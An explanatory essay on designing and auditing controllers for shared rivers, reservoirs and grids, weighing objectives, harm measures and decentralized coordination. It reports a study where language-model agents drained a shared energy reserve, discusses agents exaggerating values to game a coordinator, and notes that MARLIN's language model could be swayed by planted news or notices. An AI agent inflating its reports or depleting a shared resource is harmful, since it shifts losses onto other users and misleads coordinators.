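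In Sari's baseline scenario, this makes little difference to Egypt. Policies with a small average shortage also had small shortages in bad months, with a correlation of 0.93. But in a scenario with low river flows and fast-growing demand, the correlation disappeared (−0.09). Policies that minimized the total shortage did so by allowing large shortages in the last years of the simulation, when the reservoirs had run low. Egypt would probably care a great deal about the difference between a small total shortage and small shortages in bad months, which the four-objective version can't show.

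Other interests had no objective at all. Sari left out floods in Sudan because a model with monthly decisions is too coarse to simulate them. For lack of reliable data, the thesis also excludes the river's ecosystems and the Sudanese farmers who plant on land soaked by the yearly flood. These farmers could lose from the steadier flows that benefit others, but people choosing among the 340 policies would not see that loss in the scores.

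Adding objectives can make it harder for people to choose a policy. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of ways to choose from sets of Pareto-optimal policies, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) note that five objectives can produce hundreds of policies, and that people can find even three or four objectives overwhelming.

### Choosing one policy from hundreds

Of Sari's policies, the one that produces the most power for Ethiopia leaves Egypt 15.8 billion cubic metres a year short of its demand, while the best one for Egyptian irrigation leaves Egypt 3.5 billion short. Many of the policies leave Sudan with no shortage.

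Sari tried two rules for choosing a compromise policy. The percentile rule picks a policy that does better than the 45th percentile of the set on every objective. The scale rule picks one that scores above 0.82 on every objective, where 0 is the worst result in the set and 1 the best. Sari then tested six policies, including the two compromises, in 5,000 possible futures. The table shows how far each compromise could fall behind the best of the six in nine futures out of ten.

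| | Percentile rule | Scale rule |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's irrigation shortage (billion m³ a year) | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Months with the High Aswan Dam too low for power (percentage points) | 83 | 88 |
| Sudan's irrigation shortage (billion m³ a year) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ethiopia's hydropower (TWh a year) | 2.65 | 0.21 |

The scale rule is much better for Ethiopia and Egyptian farms, and slightly worse for Sudan. Both rules violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the compromise could change if a longer search found other policies.

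Another approach is to give people fewer policies to choose from. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim et al. look for a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for every formula in a family that runs from the plain average through the Nash product to the worst-off rule. People could then compare a few policies that each have a recognizable justification. The portfolio may leave out a policy that favours one user because of a legal right, since these formulas don't account for such rights.

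*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for fairer policies during training. That makes people's choice easier, but it again leaves the designer to make part of the judgement about fairness.

Scores alone can also mislead people. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submarine looking for treasure, where two policies with similar scores go in opposite directions. The difference matters a lot if one route enters another country's waters. On a river, two policies could cause the same average water shortage in Egypt but in different seasons.

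Mone and colleagues' method records 50 simulated runs of each policy and uses a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers that describes its behaviour. It then flags pairs of policies that score alike but behave differently. They tested it on small grid worlds and simulated robots, and they leave people to decide whether a flagged difference is important.

*Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups policies by both scores and behaviour, and shows typical moments from each group as video clips. According to Mone and colleagues, the method needs the controller's own estimates of how valuable each action is. EMODPS policies don't produce these estimates, so the method won't work directly for the strongest set of river policies. *TREX* (2026) instead explains trade-offs by grouping short segments of behaviour.

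Much less evidence exists about the people who would use these tools. The 2023 survey found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what help they need, and reported that researchers mostly rely on their own assumptions. One exception is a 2022 experiment by Dy and colleagues, which compared four common types of chart and found a limit to how many dimensions people can consider at once. Most of the charting tools are for experts, and how to support a group such as a city council remains an open question, according to Osika and colleagues.

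Zatarain Salazar and colleagues mention, though, that the Susquehanna River Basin Commission has used computer models in real negotiations to help the river's users reach compromises. Testing whether those users would understand 969 policies, or prefer GPI-LS's 90, would now be more useful than improving hypervolume by another few percent.

### Does the chooser become the hidden weight?

The objectives can largely be kept apart until people choose. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) says that people who pick a policy from a set make "an implicit trade-off between the objectives". Suppose a minister chooses a Nile policy that, compared with the runner-up, gives Ethiopia one more terawatt-hour of electricity a year and leaves Egypt two billion cubic metres shorter of water. The minister has in effect decided that the extra electricity is worth at least as much as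 the lost water. An Egyptian minister would presumably choose differently.

This is still better than a weight hidden in code, because the minister knows what Egypt loses from the choice and others can see which policies were available. But the set of policies doesn't determine who should choose. Sari's model assumes a single authority with full information and control over all four dams, and the Nile has no such authority.

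An agreed baseline would leave less discretion to whoever chooses the policy. If the farms in the dam example have a right to a gain of at least 3, the power-first policy is ruled out. If the power company also has that right, only the shared policy is left, and training a controller on a weighted sum would never have produced it.

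## Which measure of harm should the objective use?

An objective can include a user and still measure that user's losses badly. Suppose an irrigation district needs 100 units of water a year. One release rule leaves it 10 units short every year. Another meets its full need for nine years and leaves it 90 units short in the tenth. The average annual shortage is 10 units under the first rule and 9 under the second, so a controller that minimizes the average chooses the second. Farmers can cope with a 10-unit shortage by leaving some land unplanted, but a 90-unit shortage could bankrupt them.

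The average shortage favours the second rule, but two other measures favour the first. The largest shortage is 10 units under the first rule and 90 under the second. Squaring each year's shortage before averaging gives 100 for the first rule and 810 for the second. The number of years with a shortage is 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second, which favours the second even more than the average does. That count might suit a factory that has to close whenever its supply falls at all.

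Reinforcement learning uses an average by default, because it maximizes the expected total reward, but an engineer can put a squared shortage into each step's reward. The year's highest flood is harder to include because it isn't a sum over steps, but the engineer can add the highest level so far to the state and penalize only increases. *MARLIN* (2025), a design for learned control of several reservoirs, includes a weight for flood risk in populated areas and a safe level for each reservoir. Designers who agree on all those numbers could still disagree about whether to minimize the average flood or the worst one.

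The evidence on how much this choice matters comes from simulations, in which evolutionary search or conventional software decides who gets water.

### Floods in Hanoi

The four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin can hold 22.7 billion cubic metres of water and generate 4,782 megawatts. They also supply farms in the delta and help protect Hanoi from floods, where the dikes can hold back water up to 13.4 metres. Full reservoirs produce more power but leave less room for floodwater.

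In *Rival framings* (2017), Quinn, Reed and colleagues wrote four versions of the objectives for these reservoirs and used EMODPS to find policies for each.

| Version | Simulated flows | Power and water shortages | Floods in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 records of 20 years | Worst of the 50 averages | Worst of the 50 average damage scores |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 single years | Result in a 1-in-100 bad year | Peak level of the 100-year flood |
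| Expected value | 1,000 single years | Average | Peak level of the 100-year flood |
| Expected value with steady power | 1,000 single years | Average, plus how much power varies between years | Peak level of the 100-year flood |

The last three versions also required the peak of a 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, to stay below the top of the dikes. They included the goal of shortening the periods when the river is above 6 metres, the first alarm level.

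The worst-case version was meant for a very cautious operator. Its damage score is zero up to 6 metres, rises slowly to 11.25 metres and then climbs very steeply. Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, and the country's flood-control committee suggested the damage score.

Quinn and colleagues then tested every policy on 100 times as many simulated flows and scored it on the objectives of all four versions. The supposedly cautious version gave the worst flood protection. Several of its policies let the 100-year flood rise above the dikes, yet they did well on every version's measure of average or bad-year power output. The policies from the worst-first-percentile version kept that flood below the dikes but produced less power. They also had low damage scores, even though the search hadn't used that measure.

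Averaging explains much of the failure. In a hypothetical example, a flood that overtops the dikes once in 20 years and has a harm score of 1,000 adds 50 to the yearly average, the same as a minor flood that scores 50 every year. Picking the worst of 50 such averages doesn't help, because each one already combines the disaster with the quiet years.

The damage score was also unreliable. Fifty 20-year records cover 1,000 years, so they contain only about ten floods of the 100-year size or larger. Because the penalty is so steep, those few floods dominate the score, and the search can favour a policy that happened to cope with them. On the larger set of flows, damage scores were worse for nearly all the policies, including those from the other versions, and some policies changed rank. Quinn and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the measure itself as well as to the policies that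 the search found with it.

In simulation, a compromise policy from the worst-case version filled the large reservoirs early to produce more power and relied on Thac Ba, a much smaller one, to hold back floods. Once the large reservoirs were full, they had to spill, and the river sometimes overtopped the dikes while other reservoirs still had space. The compromise policy from the percentile version released some water as the reservoirs filled, and the river overtopped the dikes only when all the storage was full.

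The policies from the two expected-value versions protected Hanoi less well on new flows than on the flows used in the search. Aiming for steady power also reduced output, because the standard deviation penalizes an unusually good year as much as a bad one. The policies with the steadiest output produced about as much in an average year as the percentile version's policies did in a 1-in-100 bad year.

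A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the worst 1 percent of years get. Two policies with the same 100-year flood could have very different 500-year floods. On the Red River, the percentile policies also made larger floods less likely, but a designer should check this with a longer simulation. These policies lowered the peaks but kept the river above the first alarm level more often, which puts lasting pressure on the dikes.

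### Where the model ends

Even a good measure gives the wrong answer if the model used to calculate it leaves out something important. Dobson (2018) tested this in *Uncertainty in modelling and optimising operations of reservoir systems*, using a simplified version of a real system in south-west England. Two water companies, which supply about 400,000 and 150,000 people, share the larger of two reservoirs. The measures were each company's average water shortage and its pumping cost.

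Dobson built eight versions of the model. They differed in how they generated river flows, whether pumps could fail, when the larger reservoir had to release extra water for fisheries, and whether one model covered both companies. The last choice mattered most. In the separate models, the first company assumed that the second would always take as much as it could from the shared reservoir, and the second assumed that it could always have that water. These assumptions led the first company to pump too much water from the river and the second to rely too heavily on the shared reservoir, even though they are compatible and look cautious from the first company's side.

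Leaving the other company out of the model changed the estimated costs by up to £200 a day, or about 25 percent of the total. It also hid better options, since policies designed with the joint model left the second company with smaller shortages at the same cost, over a wide range of pumping costs for the first company.

Pump failures made much less difference, although operators often complain that models omit them. When a pump breaks, changing the water release can do little to help.

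The test worked in only one direction because a policy from the joint model needs data on both reservoirs, which the separate models don't have. The joint model also leaves out the rest of the larger supply network to which the two reservoirs belong. If adding one neighbouring reservoir can change the costs by a quarter, adding the rest of the network might change them again.

Dobson also surveyed 14 water companies and consultancies. Their biggest concern was how well their software represented the real system, and the two-company results suggest they were right to worry about this. Only two of the 14 worried about how fast the software ran, and none worried about whether it found the best solution.

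### Averages over people

Adding up shortages across users can hide a disaster, just as averaging over years can. Suppose ten farms each need 10 units of water. A controller can cut every farm's supply by a tenth or cut off one farm completely. The total shortage is 10 units either way.

Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues avoided this in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (2020) by following hundreds of individual users in Colorado's part of the upper Colorado basin. They ran the state's water model, which allocates water by the seniority of each user's right, 10,000 times. Each run covered 105 years, and the runs differed in river flows, demands, reservoir capacities and legal rules.

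A user counts as robust in a run if shortages of a given size don't happen more often than a set limit. Changing the size and the limit changed which users looked safest. The table ranks four irrigators and a diversion that carries water out of the basin.

| Test | Most to least robust |
|---|---|
| Shortages of 10% in at most 80% of years | Large right, senior right, junior right, median right, diversion |
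| Shortages of 30% in at most 30% of years | Large right, junior right, senior right, then median right and diversion (tied) |
| Shortages of 80% in at most 10% of years | Large right and senior right (tied), junior right, diversion, median right |

The irrigator with a median right passed the first test in 16 percent of runs, while the one with a junior right passed in 60 percent, even though the junior right has lower priority. The likely reason is that the junior user draws from the main river and the median user draws from a creek, where higher priority doesn't help if the creek is dry. The percentages aren't forecasts, because Hadjimichael and colleagues sampled a very wide range of conditions without estimating how likely each one was.

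The causes of failure differed too. For the irrigator with the median right, small shortages depended mostly on how early the snow melted, and severe ones on how little water the river carried in dry years. For the diversion, growth in its own demand mattered most. Hadjimichael and colleagues warn that a single measure for a whole sector such as agriculture would badly misrepresent the individual users. A controller that minimized total farm shortages could therefore still ruin some farmers.

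### Adding a measure of equity

Another option is to keep the usual objectives and add one that measures how unevenly they are met. Yang and colleagues tried this on Lake Como in northern Italy, where the operator has traditionally cared about floods and irrigation. They scored flood control, irrigation, recreation and the river's ecosystem by reliability, from 0 to 1. Their equity index is the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their mean, so a lower value is fairer.

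| Objectives used in the search | Policies scoring above 0.85 on all four interests |
|---|---|
| Floods and irrigation | 0 |
| Floods, irrigation and equity | 47 |
| All four interests | 30 |
| All four interests and equity | 49 |

Optimizing the equity index produced more compromises than treating recreation and the ecosystem as separate objectives, partly because four conflicting objectives made the search harder. In principle, a search that targets the ecosystem directly should do at least as well for the ecosystem as one that uses the index, and it did when Yang and colleagues dropped recreation as an objective.

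The index also favoured whichever interest scored lowest, which depended on the scale. Suppose flood control can score from 0.7 to 1.0, and the ecosystem from 0.6 to 0.9. A score of 0.85 on both looks equal, but it is close to the best result for the ecosystem and only halfway up the range for flood control. When Yang and colleagues rescaled each score to its own range, the fairest policies shifted towards flood control.

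Like the Gini index, this measure can favour an outcome that leaves everyone worse off. Keeping floods and irrigation as separate objectives protects them from being levelled down, but it doesn't protect recreation or the ecosystem unless they are objectives too.

### Why robustness measures disagree

Designers often want a policy that works reasonably well in many possible futures, and they can measure this in more than one way too. Suppose policy X delivers 100 units of water in a wet future, 80 in a normal one and 40 in a dry one, while policy Y delivers 75, 70 and 55.

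| Measure | X | Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average supply | 73 | 67 | X |
| Supply in the worst future | 40 | 55 | Y |
| Largest regret | 15 | 25 | X |
| Futures with at least 50 units | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Y |
| Futures with at least 75 units | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | X |

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available one in the same future. The worst-future measure applies the worst-off rule to futures instead of users. This measure and the largest regret are both cautious, but they rank the policies differently here because Y gives up so much water in the wet future.

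*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) traces disagreements between measures to three choices: what to score in each future (the raw result, the regret, or whether the result meets a threshold), whether to count all futures or only some, and how to combine the scores, such as by their average or spread. If one policy beats another in every future, the common measures agree, so the choice of measure matters most when each policy does better in some futures.

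How often that happens varies a lot. Ranking 72 plans to expand Adelaide's water supply by the average and by the worst future put only 41 percent of pairs in the same order, fewer than the 50 percent expected by chance. For flood control on Lake Como, the figure was 95 percent. A designer can't assume the choice of measure is unimportant in one basin because it was unimportant in another.

The set of futures used to test robustness also matters. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tested Colorado water users against four sets of futures: recent conditions, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a wider range covering all three. The users' robustness rankings differed between the sets.

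### Scoring every policy on every measure

The practical answer is to write several plausible versions of the problem, search for policies under each, and score every policy under all of them, as Quinn and colleagues did in Vietnam. The versions can also differ in whom they serve first, as in Sunil and colleagues' comparison of two orders of priority for an Indian reservoir. Designers can then identify policies that do well under only one version before anyone uses them.

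This can take a lot of computing time. The searches for the Red River took about 2.1 million computing hours. Those for Lake Como took only about 600 for all four versions, because it is a single lake with a much simpler release rule. Tests also need long simulations. Dobson's main results used about 33,000 years of simulated weather. With only 30 years, all of the modelling choices seemed to matter, but much of the apparent effect was due to chance.

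An operator can start by scoring existing policies on a new measure, which takes simulations but no new search. On the Red River, that step alone would have identified the policies that failed in a 100-year flood, though it would not have produced better ones.

Scoring also can't reveal a harm that every version leaves out, and it doesn't settle which measure to use when they conflict. Users can help with that choice if the designer asks what they could survive instead of asking them for a formula. The irrigation district might say that it can get through a year that is 30 units short but not one that is 50 units short. The designer can then count how often each release rule would cause a shortage the district couldn't get through.

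## What happens when each region runs its own controller?

So far, a single designer has usually chosen the objective for a whole river or grid. Neighbouring regions often run their own systems instead, and controllers that each serve their own region well can still produce a joint result that is bad for all of them. The evidence comes from game theory and simulations, several of which use learned controllers or language models.

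### How loyal controllers can fail everyone

Suppose two farming districts, A and B, pump from the same aquifer. The table gives A's gain and then B's, in invented numbers.

| | B pumps little | B pumps a lot |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps little | 6 and 6 | 0 and 8 |
| A pumps a lot | 8 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 more by pumping a lot, and the same is true for B. Two controllers that serve their own districts perfectly will therefore both pump a lot, and each district will gain 2 when it could have gained 6.

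*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations like this, in which people (principals) hand decisions to agents that then deal with one another. It separates control problems, where an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, from cooperation problems, where the agents work badly together. Either kind can come from conflicting aims or lack of ability. If A's controller maximized the volume pumped when A's farmers wanted income, that would be a control problem, and a better objective would fix it. In the table, each controller does exactly what its region wants, so the whole loss comes from failed cooperation.

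They also prove a limit on how much the principals can lose. If each agent measures gains on the same scale as its principal, it simplifies to

loss ≤ M + E + (1 − C)(W* − W₀)

The loss is how far the principals' average gain falls short of the best possible average, W*. M comes from agents whose aims differ from their principals', and E comes from agents' mistakes. W₀ is the average gain in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own action. C is the fraction of the gap between W* and W₀ that the agents recover by cooperating. For the two districts, M, E and C are all 0, so the loss can be at most 6 − 2 = 4, which is what they lose.

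Controllers that are loyal to their districts and skilled can still leave both districts with very little. If the gains in the table were 6.1, 6, 0.1 and 0 instead of 8, 6, 2 and 0, each district would end up with 0.1 instead of 6. The scales of the controllers' scores also matter. If A's controller counted in dollars and B's in cents, even perfect cooperation to maximize the sum of their scores would give B's gains 100 times the weight of A's.

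### Language models with a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with language models. Four copies of one model each managed a simulated electricity user with a private battery and access to a shared energy reserve. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce the group's future capacity, but it did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see each other's past withdrawals.

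Unlike a real battery, the reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, as a fish stock does. The agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round. When it could replace that much, all three models kept it at or very near half full. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

| With scarce supply | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
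|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall below half full | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| Same, with more reasoning | 46% | 10% | 58% |
| Average round when the reserve ran out (of 24) | 20 | 17 | 14 |

The agents could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. A plan calculated for the whole group preserved the reserve. Plans calculated for users who cared only about themselves also preserved it when each round got 95 percent of the weight of the previous one, but drained it when the weight was 90 percent. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models may have planned too little or misunderstood how the reserve refilled, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Stronger models might do better, but extra reasoning helped only one of the three models.

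### When all the controllers want the same thing

Separate controllers can perform worse than a central one even when their interests don't conflict. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in performance for maintenance planning by comparing the agents' learned policies with a nearly optimal central plan. Each of four agents maintained one deteriorating component, and all four received the same reward.

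Separate control led to an average loss of 0.3 percent when the system needed all four components and 10.3 percent when any one was enough. In the second case, even the best learning method lost 6.3 percent. Spare components make coordination harder because the agents have to settle which one to repair. Two agents may both pay for a repair, or each may leave it to the other. These percentages are for maintenance, and dispatch could be easier or harder to coordinate.

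Work on decentralized reservoirs also mostly assumes a common goal. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence*, Fu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) maximize the sum of all the reservoirs' scores. They train each controller on its own reservoir's part of that sum, plus three rules inspired by flocks of starlings. The rules encourage neighbours to make similar but not identical releases, and encourage each group to meet the river's ecological needs. On a simulated grid of reservoirs, they report 8.8 percent better performance and 27 percent less computing than centralized approaches. However, the five methods named for comparison are other multi-agent learners, some of which share information only during training.

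Their later system, *MARLIN*, adds a language model that adjusts the strength of the three rules. In simulations without the language model, it chose releases for 1,000 reservoirs in 0.18 seconds, while a central planner took about 50 seconds. This difference in speed hardly matters for a dam that changes its release every few hours. More usefully, the system kept 91 percent of its performance when measurements had 15 percent noise, while the central planner kept 43 percent.

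In the simulations of both reservoir systems, no dam owner wants more water at a neighbour's expense, so the results can't show whether countries such as Ethiopia and Egypt would follow the rules.

### Exchanging forecasts and plans

The least demanding remedy is for controllers to share their forecasts and plans. Suppose dams on two tributaries each need to release 60 units of water on either Monday or Tuesday, and the town where the rivers meet can handle 100 units a day. The town floods if both dams release on Monday. But if one controller announces a Monday release, the other can wait until Tuesday without any disadvantage.

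Exchanging information requires inflow forecasts, planned releases and enough trust to act on them. River gauges can later confirm whether the operator followed the plan. In simulations of the Zambezi, exchanging information helped the delta without making the upstream operators worse off. It would not help the two pumping districts, because A still gains 2 by pumping a lot after B announces that it will pump little.

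### Sharing part of the reward

A designer can change that incentive by giving each controller a stake in its neighbours' results. With n controllers, each keeps a fraction s of its own reward Rᵢ and divides the rest equally among the others:

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

In the pumping example, if B pumps little, A's controller scores 6 for pumping little and 8 × s for pumping a lot, so it pumps little whenever s is below three-quarters. The threshold is the same if B pumps a lot. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses the term "self-interest level" for the largest share that agents can keep while still cooperating.

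Reward sharing works less well when a controller can choose any amount of water. In the two-region river example, an upstream controller that keeps a fraction s of its reward takes 100s units, so it takes 75 units if it keeps three-quarters. It takes the best amount, 50 units, only if it keeps half and so counts both regions equally.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tested reward sharing with learning agents that started with separate rewards. In one game, agents harvest apples that regrow faster when more remain, and an emptied patch never recovers. Groups of two to four agents preserved the apples, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. Each agent got the full benefit of the apples it picked but bore a smaller share of the later loss.

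Willis and colleagues then continued training while the agents shared a growing portion of their rewards. In one of their two seven-agent games, the total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 percent of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29 percent. At 29 percent, each agent still gave its own reward about two and a half times as much weight as any one neighbour's, so the improvement did not require a full common reward, in which everyone counts equally.

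Engineers can write a share of the neighbours' gains into each controller's score, so the regions don't have to pay each other. But each controller then needs a reliable and comparable measure of its neighbours' gains. A district that reports double its true gains would double its influence on the other controllers. An upstream region may also refuse to share, since it does better alone.

### Prices and limits at the boundary

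A price or limit lets each region keep its own objective. In the pumping example, any charge above 2 for heavy pumping makes both controllers pump little. The harm to the neighbour is 6, so a regulator could set the charge well below or somewhat above that and get the same result. A ban on heavy pumping would also work. Either remedy needs a meter that both districts trust and an authority that can collect the charge or enforce the ban, but neither district has to reveal its objective.

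*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) compared a tax with appeals to altruism in a simulation of the Amu Darya in Central Asia. Each year for 100 years, nine households along the river chose how many fields to irrigate, and they could also fish in the lake at the river's end. Without a tax, the six households furthest downstream were in debt within ten years. With a tax that rose with the number of fields a farmer and a neighbour planned to irrigate, every household could both farm and fish, and finished with a budget between 4,042 and 4,620.

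In other runs, language models chose the number of fields after a prompt told them to be selfish, balanced or altruistic. At least one household ended in debt under every combination of model and prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough. They describe the prompts' effect as consistent, but in their results for one version with the model gpt-oss-20b, the poorest household ended deeper in debt with altruistic farmers (−3,122) than with selfish ones (−895).

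The comparison also doesn't fairly test taxes against prompts, because a conventional solver chose the number of fields in the runs with the tax. Even without the tax, that solver left the poorest household at only −246. A fair test would tax the language-model farmers too. Central control didn't guarantee success either. A simulated national authority divided the fields equally but predicted the river's flow badly, and farming eventually collapsed.

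### Who should cut back under a shared limit?

A limit on total water use does not determine how much each region must give up. Suppose two regions, A and B, each want 60 units of water but can take only 100 together, and each region's loss is half the square of its cut. If a penalty for exceeding the limit falls equally on both, each gives up 10 units. If three-quarters of the penalty falls on B, B gives up 15 and A gives up 5, for the same total use of 100.

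Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, present a method for learning these shares. The agents have separate rewards, and agent i trains on

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

where rᵢ is its own reward, c is the shared cost, N is the number of agents and ρᵢ is its share of the penalty. The overall penalty, λ, rises when the total cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. To improve the shares, the software trains temporary copies of the agents for a few updates and estimates which change would raise the sum of their original rewards.

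In a simulation of three buildings with a joint limit on electricity demand, the method improved total comfort by 14 percent over equal shares. Average demand above the grid cap was 28.73 kilowatt-hours, just within the allowance of 28.76. In one run, two buildings bore 40 and 39 percent of the penalty and the third bore 22 percent.

The first two buildings had been too cold, so using less cooling made them more comfortable. The gain in that run therefore came largely from correcting the buildings' poor control, and it provides little evidence about how to share a real loss of comfort. The method was also sensitive to its settings, and three of the six alternatives that Cao and colleagues tried gave worse comfort than equal shares.

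Even if the method worked perfectly, it would choose the shares that maximize a sum. In the example of the two districts, if A's losses counted three times as much as B's, the method would have B make three-quarters of the cut. B could reasonably object that it has a right to half the water.

### Negotiating through a coordinator

In distributed model predictive control, each region plans several steps ahead with its own software, and a coordinator divides the shared resource. Nogueira, Bourdais and Guéguen (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Corrupted Information in Distributed Model Predictive Control*, describe an established version. The coordinator proposes an allocation. Each controller makes its best plan with that amount and reports λᵢ, the value of one more unit. The coordinator then updates each allocation θᵢ:

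θᵢ ← θᵢ + ρ(λᵢ − average λ)

Here ρ sets the size of the adjustment. Controllers that report an above-average value receive more, and the exchange continues until the values are equal. Each controller then carries out the first step of its plan, and the process repeats for the next period.

Suppose both regions have the benefit function from the two-region example, and the coordinator first offers upstream 80 units and downstream 20. They report values of 2 and 8. If ρ is 5, the next offers are 65 and 35, then 57.5 and 42.5, approaching 50 each. The coordinator reaches the joint optimum without seeing either region's crops, costs or plans. But both regions must agree to maximize the sum of their benefits, report honestly and follow the final allocation.

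### Counting other people's future

A region can also act considerately on its own. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposed adding a term to a learning agent's reward for the future welfare of others and their ability to act, where "others" includes natural processes such as waterways as well as other agents. Suppose the last 10 units of water in a reservoir are worth 12 to the reservoir's owner this season but would be worth 30 to people downstream next season. A controller that gives the downstream value half weight scores 15 for leaving the water and 12 for using it, so it leaves the water. At a weight of 0.3, leaving the water would score only 9, so the controller would use it.

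This needs no agreement, but the designer must estimate what others will want and how much they could achieve. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewarded an agent for leaving future tasks possible and compared the outcome with a baseline policy. Without a baseline, a controller might interfere with a neighbour's legitimate water use to keep more options open. Choosing the baseline raises the same questions of entitlement as before.

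### Cooperating with a selfish neighbour

A controller that maximizes the sum of both districts' gains is easy to exploit. If A uses one and B pumps a lot, A's controller still pumps little, because the total gain is then 8, compared with 4 if both pump a lot. B gains all 8 and A gains nothing, so B has no reason to change. A better-trained version of A's controller would make the same choice.

A coordinator is also vulnerable to false reports. If the downstream region doubles every value it reports, the negotiation settles at 67 units for downstream and 33 for upstream. Compared with the honest result, downstream gains 69 and upstream loses 97. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found, in an example with four agents, that when one exaggerated its need, its own cost fell and everyone else's rose. Some false reports can also stop the negotiation from settling.

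Their defence relies on the value of another unit falling along a straight line, with a slope that stays the same over time, in the systems they study. Before negotiating, the coordinator sends random trial allocations and estimates the slope from the replies. It then compares this estimate with a slope from trusted past data. In the river example, the honest value falls by 0.1 for each extra unit and the doubled reports fall by 0.2, so the coordinator can detect the change and halve the reports.

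Nogueira and colleagues assume that a dishonest agent multiplies its true values. If downstream instead added 3 to every report, the slope would still be 0.1, and downstream would get 65 units without triggering the alarm. A region that reported honestly could also trigger the alarm by planting different crops. Meters and satellite estimates of water use would therefore still be useful. *MARLIN*'s language model adjusts coordination partly in response to news, regulatory notices and stakeholders' preferences, so a region might instead influence the releases by influencing those texts.

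When neighbours meet repeatedly, a controller can make its cooperation conditional. Suppose A pumps little until B pumps a lot, and then pumps a lot in every later season. If B cheats, it gains 8 once and 2 a season afterwards, instead of 6 every season. With a discount factor of γ per season, cooperation is at least as good for B if

6/(1 − γ) ≥ 8 + 2γ/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be at least one-third. But if a faulty meter makes B appear to cheat, both districts lose 4 a season from then on. A shorter retaliation would limit that damage, though it would also deter less.

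Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and penalties that start small and grow. The language-model agents in their experiment had no monitoring or penalties, so the results don't show whether such rules would have saved the reserve.

Reciprocity also requires each side to have something the other needs. Two districts on one aquifer can harm each other equally, but a downstream region can't hold back water from an upstream one. The downstream region has to offer or withhold something else, such as money or the winter fuel that Kyrgyzstan received in exchange for summer water.

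## How can an operator test whose interests a controller serves?

A district that runs short of water can't tell from its own meters whether the controller upstream gives it no weight, underestimates its needs or has no water to send. An operator with access to the controller and a simulator can find out. Five tests help: listing the users, replaying past years, changing one user's demand, reading shadow prices, and inferring the weights that would explain the controller's decisions. The evidence for these tests comes from simulated rivers and records of human-operated dams, and none of the studies audits a learned controller in service.

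### List every user

The easiest test doesn't require a simulator. The operator lists everyone the controller's decisions could affect and notes whether the objective has a term for their losses, whether a constraint protects them, and whether the model calculates what happens to them. To find users who are easy to overlook, the operator can trace a decision's effects on water downstream and on power flow across the grid until they are too small to measure, even if this leads into a neighbour's territory.

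Julianna Quinn's *Balancing conflicting water demands in Hanoi and the surrounding Red River delta* (UVA Darden, 2019) shows why the list needs separate entries for the objective and the model. Quinn's team had models of the Red River's reservoirs, floods and sediment, but its first policies had objectives only for floods, water supply and hydropower. Adding an objective for sediment would take fairly little work because the team already had a model of it. The river also supports major fisheries, and dams can stop fish and larvae from moving along it. The article mentions no model of fish, so a designer would probably have to build one before an objective could include them. Quinn describes environmental objectives as a longer-term goal.

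A list of the objective's terms shows whether a user is included but not how much that user counts, so the operator also has to look at what the controller does. In the exercise on California's delta smelt, the fish had its own term, but the top-ranked options were still the worst ones for it.

### Replay past years

In a counterfactual replay, the operator simulates the controller and a reference policy over the same years, with the same starting storage, inflows and demands. The operator then calculates each user's gain or loss from the difference between the runs, and reports dry years separately so that an average doesn't hide them. The result depends on which reference policy the operator chooses and how harm is measured. For example, minimizing expected damage may not prevent severe floods, as Quinn and colleagues found on the Red River.

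Both policies should also have the same information. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies designed with forecasts had an 18 percent larger hypervolume than policies without them. If only the new controller had forecasts, a replay could make its objective look better for users when the gains came from the forecasts.

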